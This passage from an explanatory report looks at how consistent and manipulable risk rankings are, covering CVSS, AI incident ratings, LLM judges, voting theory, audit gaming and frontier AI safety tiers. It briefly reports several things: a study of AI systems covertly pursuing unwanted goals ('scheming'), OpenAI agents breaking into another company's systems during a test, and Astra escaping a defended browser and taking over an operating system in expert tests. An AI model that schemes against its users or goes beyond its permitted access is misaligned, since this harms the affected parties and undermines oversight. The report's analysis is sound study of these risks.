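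Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different severity band, and 68% of these participants put at least one flaw in a different band. Of the changed ratings, 27 were higher and 24 lower, so people had not just become more worried about the flaws. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the correct answers. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

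The study also shows that judges can agree and be wrong. According to the documentation, the "availability" question covers whether the affected service keeps running, not whether its data can be reached. When asked what the question covers, only 74 people (38%) gave that answer, while 112 (57%) included the data. A panel drawn from the 112 would be perfectly reliable on this point but not valid. A mixed panel would have a lower kappa, but someone on it might point out the mistake.

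Organisations that publish their scores still disagree. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the US National Vulnerability Database's scores for software flaws with those from software makers, researchers and other bodies. The scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws (61%). Individual bodies were also inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's flaws that had identical descriptions, the same type of weakness and the same affected product, Microsoft's ratings varied within 75 of the 159 groups. The national database's ratings varied within 62 of its own 159 groups.

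Some of these differences are legitimate. A company that ships software with extra protection switched on can correctly score a flaw lower than the original developer does. Similarly, a hospital with good backups could rate an attack on its network as milder than a hospital without them would. Kappa counts this as disagreement, so when it is low, people should ask judges for their reasons before blaming carelessness.

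Agreement also means little unless the ratings are independent. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of disagreement were about eight times higher when the outside body published its score first than when the national database did. This may be because bodies that score second copy the database.

People can also mistake a difference in purpose for unreliability. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for prioritising flaws and found kappas between −0.01 and 0.01. CVSS measures severity, while one of the others predicts whether attackers will exploit the flaw. These two orders need not match, just as ranking the five AI risks by likelihood need not give the same order as ranking them by severity.

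### What people mean by "unlikely"

When a panel labels a risk "unlikely", readers have to infer what probability it means. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person tends to use such words consistently, but people differ from one another, so "likely" might mean at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. Some studies have found that even one person's reading of a word changes with context, such as how common the event usually is. "Unlikely" could therefore mean a different probability for voice-clone fraud than for a pandemic release.

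The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether people read probability words more consistently when given a key that assigns each word a numerical range. They used the key from the reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's readings matched the key poorly, and giving them the key reduced the inconsistency only slightly. The ranges people assigned to different words overlapped, and some people even reversed the order of the words. People also read words for high probabilities as too low and words for low ones as too high. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often ignore such keys.

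The keys also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the IPCC and 60–90% for NATO, so the hiring tool's 65% is "likely" only under NATO's key. Such scales are typically symmetrical, so a key with a top band of 99–100% usually has a bottom band of 0–1%. That band contains every plausible probability for E, so a reader who followed the key perfectly would still not know where to rank E.

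### Comparisons in exam marking

Exam researchers call pairwise comparison "comparative judgment" and have studied it as an alternative to marking exam scripts one at a time. The usual reliability coefficient estimates the share of the variation in the fitted scores that isn't random error.

A rough calculation shows how many comparisons a reliable ranking needs. If a script one standard deviation above the average beats an average script 73% of the time, and examiners compare each script with others of similar quality, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reliability of about *n*/(*n* + 4), where *n* is the number of comparisons per script. Ten comparisons per script give 0.71, 16 give 0.80 and 36 give 0.90. Items that differ more need fewer comparisons.

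Adaptive comparative judgment pairs scripts whose scores so far are similar. The assessment researcher Tom Bramley found that this inflates the reliability coefficient. Suppose 32 players enter a five-round tournament in which coin tosses decide every match and winners always play winners. One player will finish with five wins, and the model will give that player an especially high score because all the opponents also had perfect records when they met. Luck has spread the scores out, and much of that spread is counted as real difference when the coefficient is calculated. Adaptive pairing may still produce a better ranking for the same effort, as it did in Haak and Schaer's simulation, but its reliability needs a separate check. An organiser can have two groups of judges each produce a full set of scores, without sharing results, and then correlate the two sets.

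Whether comparisons beat ratings for the same amount of judging time depends on how slow and unreliable the ratings are. With 36 comparisons per risk, a list of 24 AI risks needs 432 comparisons, since each one covers two risks. At 12 seconds each, they take about 86 minutes in total. If ratings agree as well as those in the bereavement study (0.58), reaching a reliability of 0.90 requires averaging seven judges' ratings of each risk, or 168 ratings in total. Comparisons then save time only if each rating takes more than about half a minute. If a single judge's ratings have a reliability of only 0.3, each risk needs 21 judges, and comparisons save time if each rating takes more than about 10 seconds.

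Ticking a five-point scale can easily be faster than that. But the users in Wunder and colleagues' survey took a median of five minutes per flaw, and careful ratings of AI risks are likely to be slow too. Both calculations assume that the judges' errors are independent. If all the judges misunderstand a risk in the same way, more judgments of either kind will make the wrong answer look more certain.

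### Severity labels for AI incidents

Databases of AI incidents are the nearest thing to a record of AI harms. Vei and colleagues write that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings, because reports are incomplete. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but didn't remove it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms are especially difficult to classify, since an editor may not be able to tell whether the harm occurred or only could have. It can also be unclear what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the state wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor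 could record this as one event or as a separate harm to each family. Paeth and colleagues give no figures for agreement between annotators.

In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents and rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement was only "fair", with a weighted kappa of 0.31. They agreed more when they placed the incidents in the risk tiers of the AI Act (0.56). These figures are imprecise because there were only ten incidents. The reviewers were also rating harms that had already happened, using the same documents, whereas a panel that rates future harms has less evidence to use.

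The public page for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* says that the model's classifications match expert consensus about as well as two independent experts match each other. If agreement of 0.31 on severity is typical of experts, matching them is a low bar. Four of the eight models MIT tested did worse than chance at placing incidents in the AI Act's tiers. Clearer instructions brought the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the human level on every classification. But MIT developed those instructions by studying errors on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. MIT plans to hold back some incidents for later checks.

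Ratings of AI systems can be more consistent when judges answer specific questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. After two practice examples, they answered 21 questions about each threat, and a formula turned the answers into a severity band. Pairs of raters reached the same band 92% of the time, though this figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. Raters can also disagree when using CVSS, which has detailed questions and a formula too, so the method alone doesn't guarantee agreement.

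The evidence that judges receive can matter more than who the judges are. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades AI agents into levels of maturity. When only the panel changed, all eight repeat gradings gave the same level. When the evidence file also differed, the level matched in only 11 of 22 pairs. The individual ratings behind those levels matched 84% of the time and were almost never more than one step apart, but small differences were enough to change the level. Two panels ranking AI risks could similarly disagree because they read different summary sheets.

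An expert ranking can also be stable and still conflict with other evidence. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the main risks of applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking with one based on incidents and found a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, came first in the expert ranking (interval 1st to 2nd) but 12th in the incident ranking (interval 4th to 18th). This doesn't prove the experts wrong, because people may report some kinds of incident far more often than others, and a serious risk may not have caused many incidents yet.

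### Changing the model that judges

Language models can rate thousands of incidents, and their ratings usually change little when they repeat the task. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looked for cases in which an AI system covertly pursued goals its users didn't want. Two experts scored 52 social media posts by how strongly each one showed this, and their weighted kappa was 0.70. Nine language models then scored the posts three times each. Each model's kappa with itself was between 0.81 and 0.98, but agreement with the experts' consensus ranged from "fair" to 0.77. A model's consistency is therefore weak evidence that people would accept its ratings.

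The best model's 0.77 isn't comparable with the experts' 0.70, because the first measures agreement with the experts' consensus and the second measures agreement between the two experts. The consensus averages their ratings, which cancels some of their errors and raises the model's score. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third expert as good as the first two would score about 0.76 against their consensus, so the model did about as well as another expert would have. The same correction applies to MIT's pilot, which also compared models with a consensus.

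Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether a ranking stays the same when a different model does the judging. Five language models judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted, and the researchers used each model's choices to rank nine chatbots. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of chatbot pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Compared with the human ranking, two models reversed two of the 36 chatbot pairs (tau 0.89), two others reversed six (0.67), and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15 (0.17).

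Luna gave the same verdict in all three runs on 81% of the repeated pairs, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain all of its disagreement with the human votes. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair of chatbots, in 16 of 23 pairs Luna's choices still didn't settle on the chatbot that human voters preferred. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning switched off, so it might have done better with a different setting. The human votes are also an imperfect standard, because each pair of answers got only one user's vote. The larger Anthropic models agreed with the votes less than the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did, perhaps because casual voters care about different things.

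Checking one model against another is only a partial safeguard. Luna and a second model reached the same conclusion for only eight of 23 pairs of chatbots, though they were usually right when they did. The two best-aligned of the cheap models agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong. A majority vote of all five models did no better than the best single model.

Weak judges are easier to find when the right answer is known. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted a single flaw in one of two conversations and asked 21 language models to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The models' ratings covered nearly 1,200 points on the Elo scale, where a gap of that size means odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the higher-rated model. The weaker models tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly. An organisation that wants a language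 model to rank AI risks could test candidates this way on invented risks with known figures, such as A to E. But a model that passed could still be wrong about how likely a real pandemic release is.

### What nobody seems to have measured

None of these studies tested whether a new panel would rank future AI risks the same way. The 272 experts in the Delphi study saw one another's answers between rounds, so their later ratings are not an independent repeat. The table's rows are only loosely comparable because they use different statistics.

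| Method | Field | Sample | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category ratings, different judges | Bereavement risk (*German-language adaptation of the Bereavement Risk Assessment Tool (BRAT)*) | 55 raters | Alpha 0.58 |
| Category ratings, same judges later | Software flaws (Wunder and colleagues) | 59 professionals, 118 repeat ratings | 57% in the same severity band after nine months |
| Structured judgment, same judges later | Extremist violence (*Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*) | 30 | Intraclass correlation 0.83 |
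| MCDA, different panels | Drug harms, Britain and the US | Two panels | Correlation of totals 0.87 |
| Category ratings, different judges | Severity of past AI incidents (MIT) | 2 reviewers, 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| Language-model ratings, same model again | Posts about AI scheming (*Scheming in the wild*) | 9 models, 52 posts | Weighted kappa 0.81–0.98 |
| Pairwise comparison, different language models | Chatbot answers (Han and Kim) | 5 models, 4,000 pairs | Tau with the human ranking 0.17–0.89 |
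| Category ratings, same judges later | Future AI risks | None | Apparently never measured |
| Pairwise comparison by people, second panel | Future AI risks | None | Apparently never measured |
| MCDA, second panel | Future AI risks | None | Apparently never measured |
| Delphi study, second panel | Future AI risks | None | Apparently never measured |

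## How can a ranking be manipulated?

Strategic influence pushes a ranking in the direction that suits the person applying it, whereas errors caused by vague questions or thin evidence usually fall in both directions, as they did when professionals rescored software flaws. The company that sells D, the hiring tool, wants to keep it out of any tier that requires an audit. A health agency that hopes for a larger security budget gains if C, the hospital attack, ranks high. A campaigner against pandemics wants E at the top, and may sincerely think it belongs there. None of them has to lie, because many of the choices behind a ranking have several defensible answers, and each can argue for the answer that suits them.

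*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost as much as €400,000 per AI system. The Act's fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company that faces both costs has a reason to obey the wording of the law while arranging its products to fall into a cheaper category. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision" because it lies between legal avoidance and illegal evasion.

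### Changing the list, the scale or the question

The easiest way to manipulate a ranking is to split or merge entries on the list. B, voice-clone fraud, has an expected loss of $10 million a year, ahead of D's $7.8 million. A company that makes voice-cloning software could propose separate entries for calls to families and calls to businesses. If each accounts for half the loss, both rank below D. Merging can move a risk up the list. A contractor that sells hospital security could propose a single entry for "AI-aided attacks" that covers C and E. The combined entry would rank first, at $540 million a year, although C contributes only 7% of that. Overlapping entries can also split votes unintentionally, as may have happened with false information in the Delphi study.

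Moving a category boundary has the same effect as moving a risk. Suppose a "High" tier starts at an expected loss of $7.5 million a year and triggers an outside audit, and D is just above the line. D's maker can argue for a line at $8 million, or argue that the loss per incident is $11.5 million instead of $12 million, which lowers D's expected loss to $7.475 million. The second argument is hard to refute because nobody knows the loss to within 4%. Published thresholds can be just as sensitive to small changes. Saeri and colleagues use a 10% chance of catastrophe to compare the 24 risks in their study, and warn that slightly different severity definitions could move individual risks across that line.

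The choice of period doesn't affect the order by expected loss, because a longer period multiplies every expected loss by the same factor. But it can change the colours in a risk matrix. The table shows how the original nine-cell matrix colours the five risks over three periods, assuming that no risk becomes more or less likely over time.

| Period | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | C, E | A, B, D |
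| One year | D | A, B, C, E | None |
| Ten years | B, C, D | A, E | None |

The maker of the hiring tool would prefer one month, and the health agency would prefer ten years. Each could give a respectable reason, such as a monthly reporting cycle or the working life of a hospital's computers.

An advocate can also choose which scenario to cite. Someone who wants new rules can cite the 18 risks that the panel put above the 10% line under business as usual, while someone who opposes new rules can cite the five that remained above it with pragmatic mitigations.

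A developer can also choose what to compare its model with. Developers of the most capable models often report marginal risk, which is the increase over some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues note that the baselines vary and include a company's own previous model and its competitors' models. Suppose each new model makes E 20% more likely than the last. Each increase looks modest, but after five releases E is about 2.5 times as likely, and its expected loss has risen from $500 million to more than $1.2 billion a year.

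In MCDA, the choice of criteria can matter as much as the weights. If the panel that scored C, B and D on physical harm, economic loss and rights gives all three criteria equal weight, which sounds neutral, C scores 50, B 42 and D 40. A campaigner for fair hiring might then persuade the panel to replace "rights" with two criteria, "discrimination" and "access to work". If each risk gets its old rights score on both, equal weights give D 55, C 40 and B 36. D, the hiring tool, moves from last to first, although the panel has not changed its view of any harm.

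### Choosing the judges, adding a decoy and misreporting

Suppose seven judges rank three risks, E, C and B, using the Borda count, which gives each judge's top risk 2 points, the middle one 1 and the bottom one 0. Four judges rank the risks E, C, B and three rank them C, E, B, so E beats C by 11 points to 10.

The three judges who prefer C can change the result by reporting C, B, E, which puts the pandemic below voice-clone fraud, though none of them believes that. C then wins by 10 points to 8. C would still win if only two of them did this, and would tie if only one did.

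The other four can retaliate by reporting E, B, C. E wins again, but B comes second, although all seven judges think it is the least serious of the three risks.

An organiser can make C win without any false answers by replacing one of E's four supporters with a supporter of C. Adding a decoy, such as an attack on a single small hospital, also works if every judge ranks it directly below C. With the decoy added, each judge gives the four risks 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first place to last. E's supporters still give E one point more than C, but C's supporters now give C two points more than E, because they rank the decoy between the two.

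| What happens | E | C | B | Decoy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven judges answer honestly | 11 | 10 | 0 | – | E |
| Three judges put E last | 8 | 10 | 3 | – | C |
| The other four also put C last | 8 | 6 | 7 | – | E |
| One supporter of C replaces a supporter of E | 10 | 11 | 0 | – | C |
| The decoy joins the list | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 | C |

The analytic hierarchy process has a similar weakness, since a near-copy of one risk can reverse the order of two others.

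Choosing the judges is a problem in AI. Ziosi and colleagues cite research that found many early audits of AI systems described as external were partly under the developer's control. The developer selected the assessor, paid for the work and defined its scope, and could sometimes stop the assessor from publishing a bad result.

### What Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rule out

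The economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 that explains why decoys are so hard to eliminate. It covers any rule that combines the rankings of two or more judges into a group ranking of at least three items. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. (Consistent means that if E is above C and C is above B, E is above B.)
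- If every judge ranks one item above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two items depends only on how each judge orders those two.
- No judge is a dictator, whose preference between any two items always becomes the group's.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, since the decoy reversed the group's order of E and C although no judge had changed their mind about either. Majority voting on each pair meets that condition but breaks the first, because majorities can rank one risk above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Letting the chair always decide alone meets the first three conditions but breaks the last.

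In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a result about judges who misreport their rankings, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. It applies to any rule that picks one winner from the judges' rankings, accepts every possible ranking without ties, and can produce at least three different winners. Under such a rule, either one judge always gets their favourite among the items that can win, or in some situation a judge can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. In the Borda example, a single supporter of C can do this if ties go to the risk that comes first in the alphabet.

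So no ordinal method can always produce a ranking, order any two risks without being affected by the others on the list, and never reward a judge for misreporting, unless it lets one judge decide. But the theorems don't show that judges often misreport. To benefit, a judge has to know roughly what the others will say, and misreporting can backfire. A Delphi study gives judges this information between rounds. With only two risks to choose between, majority voting gives no judge a reason to misreport.

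Arrow's result doesn't apply to scores because he assumed that judges supply only an order. If judges score each risk from 0 to 100 and the panel averages the scores, the group's order of E and C depends only on the scores for E and C. Adding a decoy then can't change that order, provided that judges don't adjust their other scores when it appears. Unlike rankings, though, averaged scores require one judge's 80 to mean the same as another's.

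Scores don't prevent misreporting either. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure that doesn't involve chance and has at least three possible outcomes, whatever form the answers take. It shows that unless one person can dictate the outcome, someone's best answer will sometimes depend on what the others say.

Scores can make a result easier to manipulate. Suppose E's four supporters give E 100 and C 80, and C's three supporters give C 100 and E 90. E wins by 670 to 620. If one of C's supporters changes E's score to 0, C wins by 620 to 580. Under the Borda count, two of C's supporters had to misreport to change the winner.

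Medians are harder to manipulate this way. E's median score is 100 and C's is 80, and both stay the same even if all three of C's supporters score E at 0. But a median also leaves out strong views held by fewer than half the judges, so it could hide a well-founded warning about E.

### Observed gaming

The best evidence of figures bunched just under a threshold comes from pollution control. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring tools, cites a two-year experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher.

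The New York law covers real products like D. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. It applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so two employers using the same software can reach different answers.

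In *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for audits by 391 employers and found 18. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Only nine were below 0.8, which by convention is a warning sign of discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

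Employers have a clear motive to hide bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost more than the city's fines. The researchers still couldn't prove that employers did this, since an employer with no published audit may not use such a tool at all. The law's enforcement hasn't settled the matter, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit found it "ineffective".

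Changing a definition can change which risks get flagged. The US government's public inventory of its own AI uses, a kind of risk register, is an example. In 2024, agencies had to flag uses that affected rights or safety and could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. In 2025, a new "high-impact" label covered uses that were "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 got the new label and 32 did not, while eight other uses gained a label for the first time. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

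The high-impact label burdens agencies, which had to bring high-impact uses into line with risk rules by early April 2026 or stop using them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, in some cases removing the label. Agencies also listed 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. Honest officials would also remove labels under a narrower definition, so the timing and totals don't show that any agency acted strategically.

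The dispute is sharpest over the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The Justice Department labelled 36% of its uses and Veterans Affairs 59%. One HHS entry from 2024 described a tool that would recommend to staff which reports about the safety of migrant children to handle first. A similar entry in 2025 has a different title, doesn't mention priorities and isn't labelled high-impact.

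A critic from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said the department's justifications were only two sentences long, too short to show whether it had interpreted the definition faithfully. FedScoop says it isn't clear whether the department has misclassified anything.

### The AI Act: mostly argument so far

The AI Act gives companies similar room for judgment. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that Article 6(3) lets companies declassify a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk in actual use. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies may break up or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid thresholds without making them much safer. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that companies may game thresholds and definitions. These arguments are based on companies' incentives and include no data on how often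 such gaming happens.

Yew and colleagues looked for examples of companies gaming the AI Act but found little documentation, because companies were still working out how to respond to it. They rely instead on precedents from other fields. For example, Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck instead of a passenger car, which brought it under looser environmental rules. These precedents suggest that companies are likely to game the Act, but they can't show how common this will be or how much harm it will do.

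### Which defences work?

If a panel fixes its definitions before anyone scores, nobody can move a boundary after seeing which side their risk falls on. This takes little effort and also reduces honest disagreement. But it does little if the people with a stake decide whether a definition applies to them. New York published its final rules before it began to enforce the law, but employers could still decide that the rules didn't cover their tools.

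The defence with the strongest evidence is changing who chooses and pays the assessor. In the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. They also sent other inspectors to repeat some measurements, and later paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors under the usual system, far fewer plants falsely appeared to meet the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

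The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much random assignment contributed. The experiment also depended on emissions that a second inspector could measure. An outside assessor of D could rerun the hiring tool on the same applications, but nobody can repeat a measurement of E's probability.

An outside assessor may also not be independent enough to prevent manipulation. New York requires auditors with no financial stake in the employer, but employers still choose and pay them, and can leave a bad audit unpublished. Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to carry out risk assessments. Ziosi and colleagues list further proposals, including pooled funding, rotating auditors from a list that a regulator manages, and a legal right to publish critical findings, but say it is still unclear how anyone would enforce them.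 The same precautions would suit a facilitator who runs a ranking panel, though no experiment seems to have tested them there.

Publishing individual judgments lets other people recount them. In the Borda example, E loses on points after C's three supporters misreport, but four of the seven published rankings still put E above C, and four put E above B. Points and head-to-head results can also disagree when everyone is honest, but the disagreement shows readers which rankings to ask about.

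Publishing experts' names would make false answers more embarrassing, but it would also expose the experts to pressure from employers and colleagues. Saeri and colleagues published their data but kept the answers anonymous. They acknowledge that some panel members may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and argue that anonymous, pooled answers limit the effect of those interests. But anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking whether experts from AI companies rated their companies' risks lower than other experts did.

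A sensitivity analysis can vary the judges and the boundaries as well as the weights. If the organiser of the Borda panel removes any one of E's supporters, E and C tie at 9 points each. The panel could then report that E and C are level, and there would be less to gain from influencing one judge. But an analyst with a stake in the result can choose to test only the changes that don't affect it. To prevent this, the panel can let people who dislike the result choose some of the tests.

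The organiser of a pairwise comparison can assign pairs at random, so that judges can't vote only on the risk they want to promote. Friedman did this, and each risk appeared in about one pair in 50. To raise a risk's share of wins by ten percentage points, at least a tenth of the respondents would have had to vote for it regardless of what they believed. In an open poll where people can vote as often as they like, a handful of campaigners could raise it by as much.

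This protection comes from arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested it against a real attempt to manipulate a ranking of risks. It also doesn't prevent an organiser from manipulating the ranking through the choice of risks to list and the wording of the question.

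## When is a ranking enough to act on, and would numbers do better?

Even if nobody has manipulated the ranking, every panel reproduces it, and E, C, B, D, A is the right order, a government that knows only this order can't tell whether any of the five risks is acceptable or where its money would do the most good.

If every loss in the example were a thousand times smaller, the order would stay the same, but the expected loss would be $500,000 a year for E, the pandemic agent, and $1,800 for A, the benefits chatbot. The government could reasonably ignore all five risks. If every loss were a thousand times larger, even A would have an expected loss of $1.8 billion a year. The need to act doesn't always follow the order either. A court can order a benefits office to correct its chatbot even though A ranks last. A hospital whose own list starts with C, an attack on its network, may have to accept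 some of that risk because it can't treat patients without a network.

### Spending a budget of $10 million

Suppose the government has $10 million a year and three measures to choose from, with invented costs and effects.

| Measure against | Cost ($ million a year) | Share of expected loss removed | Expected loss prevented ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: pandemic agent | 10 | 2% | 10 |
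| C: hospital attack | 5 | 50% | 20 |
| B: voice-clone fraud | 5 | 60% | 6 |

A government that works down the ranking spends its whole budget on E, the worst risk, and prevents $10 million of expected loss. If it skips E and pays for the other two measures, it prevents $26 million for the same money.

The measure against E would come out ahead if E's yearly probability were above about 1 in 770 instead of 1 in 2,000, or for anyone who thinks that a dollar lost in a pandemic matters more than 2.6 times as much as a dollar lost to fraud or a hospital attack. So the choice depends on facts and values that people can argue about, but also on how much each measure achieves, which a ranking of risks leaves out. A panel could rank the measures instead, as Caulkins and colleagues wanted for drug policies, but its members would then have to judge costs and effects as well as harms.

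### Tiers as a fixed line

Tiers let people decide whether a risk is acceptable without estimating its probability. The designer of a tier describes a condition in advance, and any risk that meets it triggers an action, regardless of what else is on the list.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* works this way. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what its model can do. It may also use other metrics, such as estimates of the risk. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers, so that there is still one left to trigger further action. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer can use other criteria, except for the four risks that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

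The company then judges whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements to the model after testing, capabilities the tests missed, and safeguards that people get around. If the risk isn't acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections and assess it again.

The Code lets companies describe the harm in words, but it still requires each company to estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier the company has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

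### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI was using tiers before the Code existed. In its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "High" means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means it could open up new ones. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

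In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, was Critical, and paused some of the work on it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the definition, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

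The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of the development and release, tighten its safeguards, and limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Some of the delay instead came from a two-week pause in training after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

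OpenAI's announcement contains no probability of an attack and no expected loss. A tier was enough to decide that the company should do more, but it was much less help in deciding when the company had done enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how many attackers try, how often, and what they could do if they succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten would get through at least once 59% of the time. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks some requests separately, but the tier doesn't help to estimate that chance.

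The action also depends on how a company treats doubt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian rules, explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This rule implicitly sets a probability above which the company acts. Suppose a delay costs $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss if the model turned out to be dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 40% can agree to wait, since both exceed 1%.

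### Capability is a stand-in for risk

The main objection to these tiers is that they measure what a model can do, while the public cares about the harm that results. A weaker model that anyone can download may lead to more attacks on hospitals than a Critical model that stays in a laboratory. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argue that nobody can know how much safeguards reduce risk without measuring the risk itself. They also object that testing capabilities one at a time leaves out how those capabilities combine, how attackers behave and how well targets defend themselves.

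OpenAI's documents show how loosely a capability can be tied to an amount of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The top cyber tier in the second document has the same two conditions as "Critical" in the first, so the same description of capability is paired with dollar amounts at least a hundred times apart. C's loss of $400 million is below both amounts, so C would count as severe only if enough patients died.

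That top tier also creates a problem under Measure 4.1. The published framework has three cyber tiers, and Astra meets the conditions for the third. This leaves no higher cyber tier for Astra to reach, unless OpenAI has since added one or includes one in the full version it gives to the EU.

Other companies' frameworks are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached. Several companies also judged their risk relative to competitors. This uses a ranking where a fixed limit is needed, because each company could still pass if all of them became more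 dangerous together.

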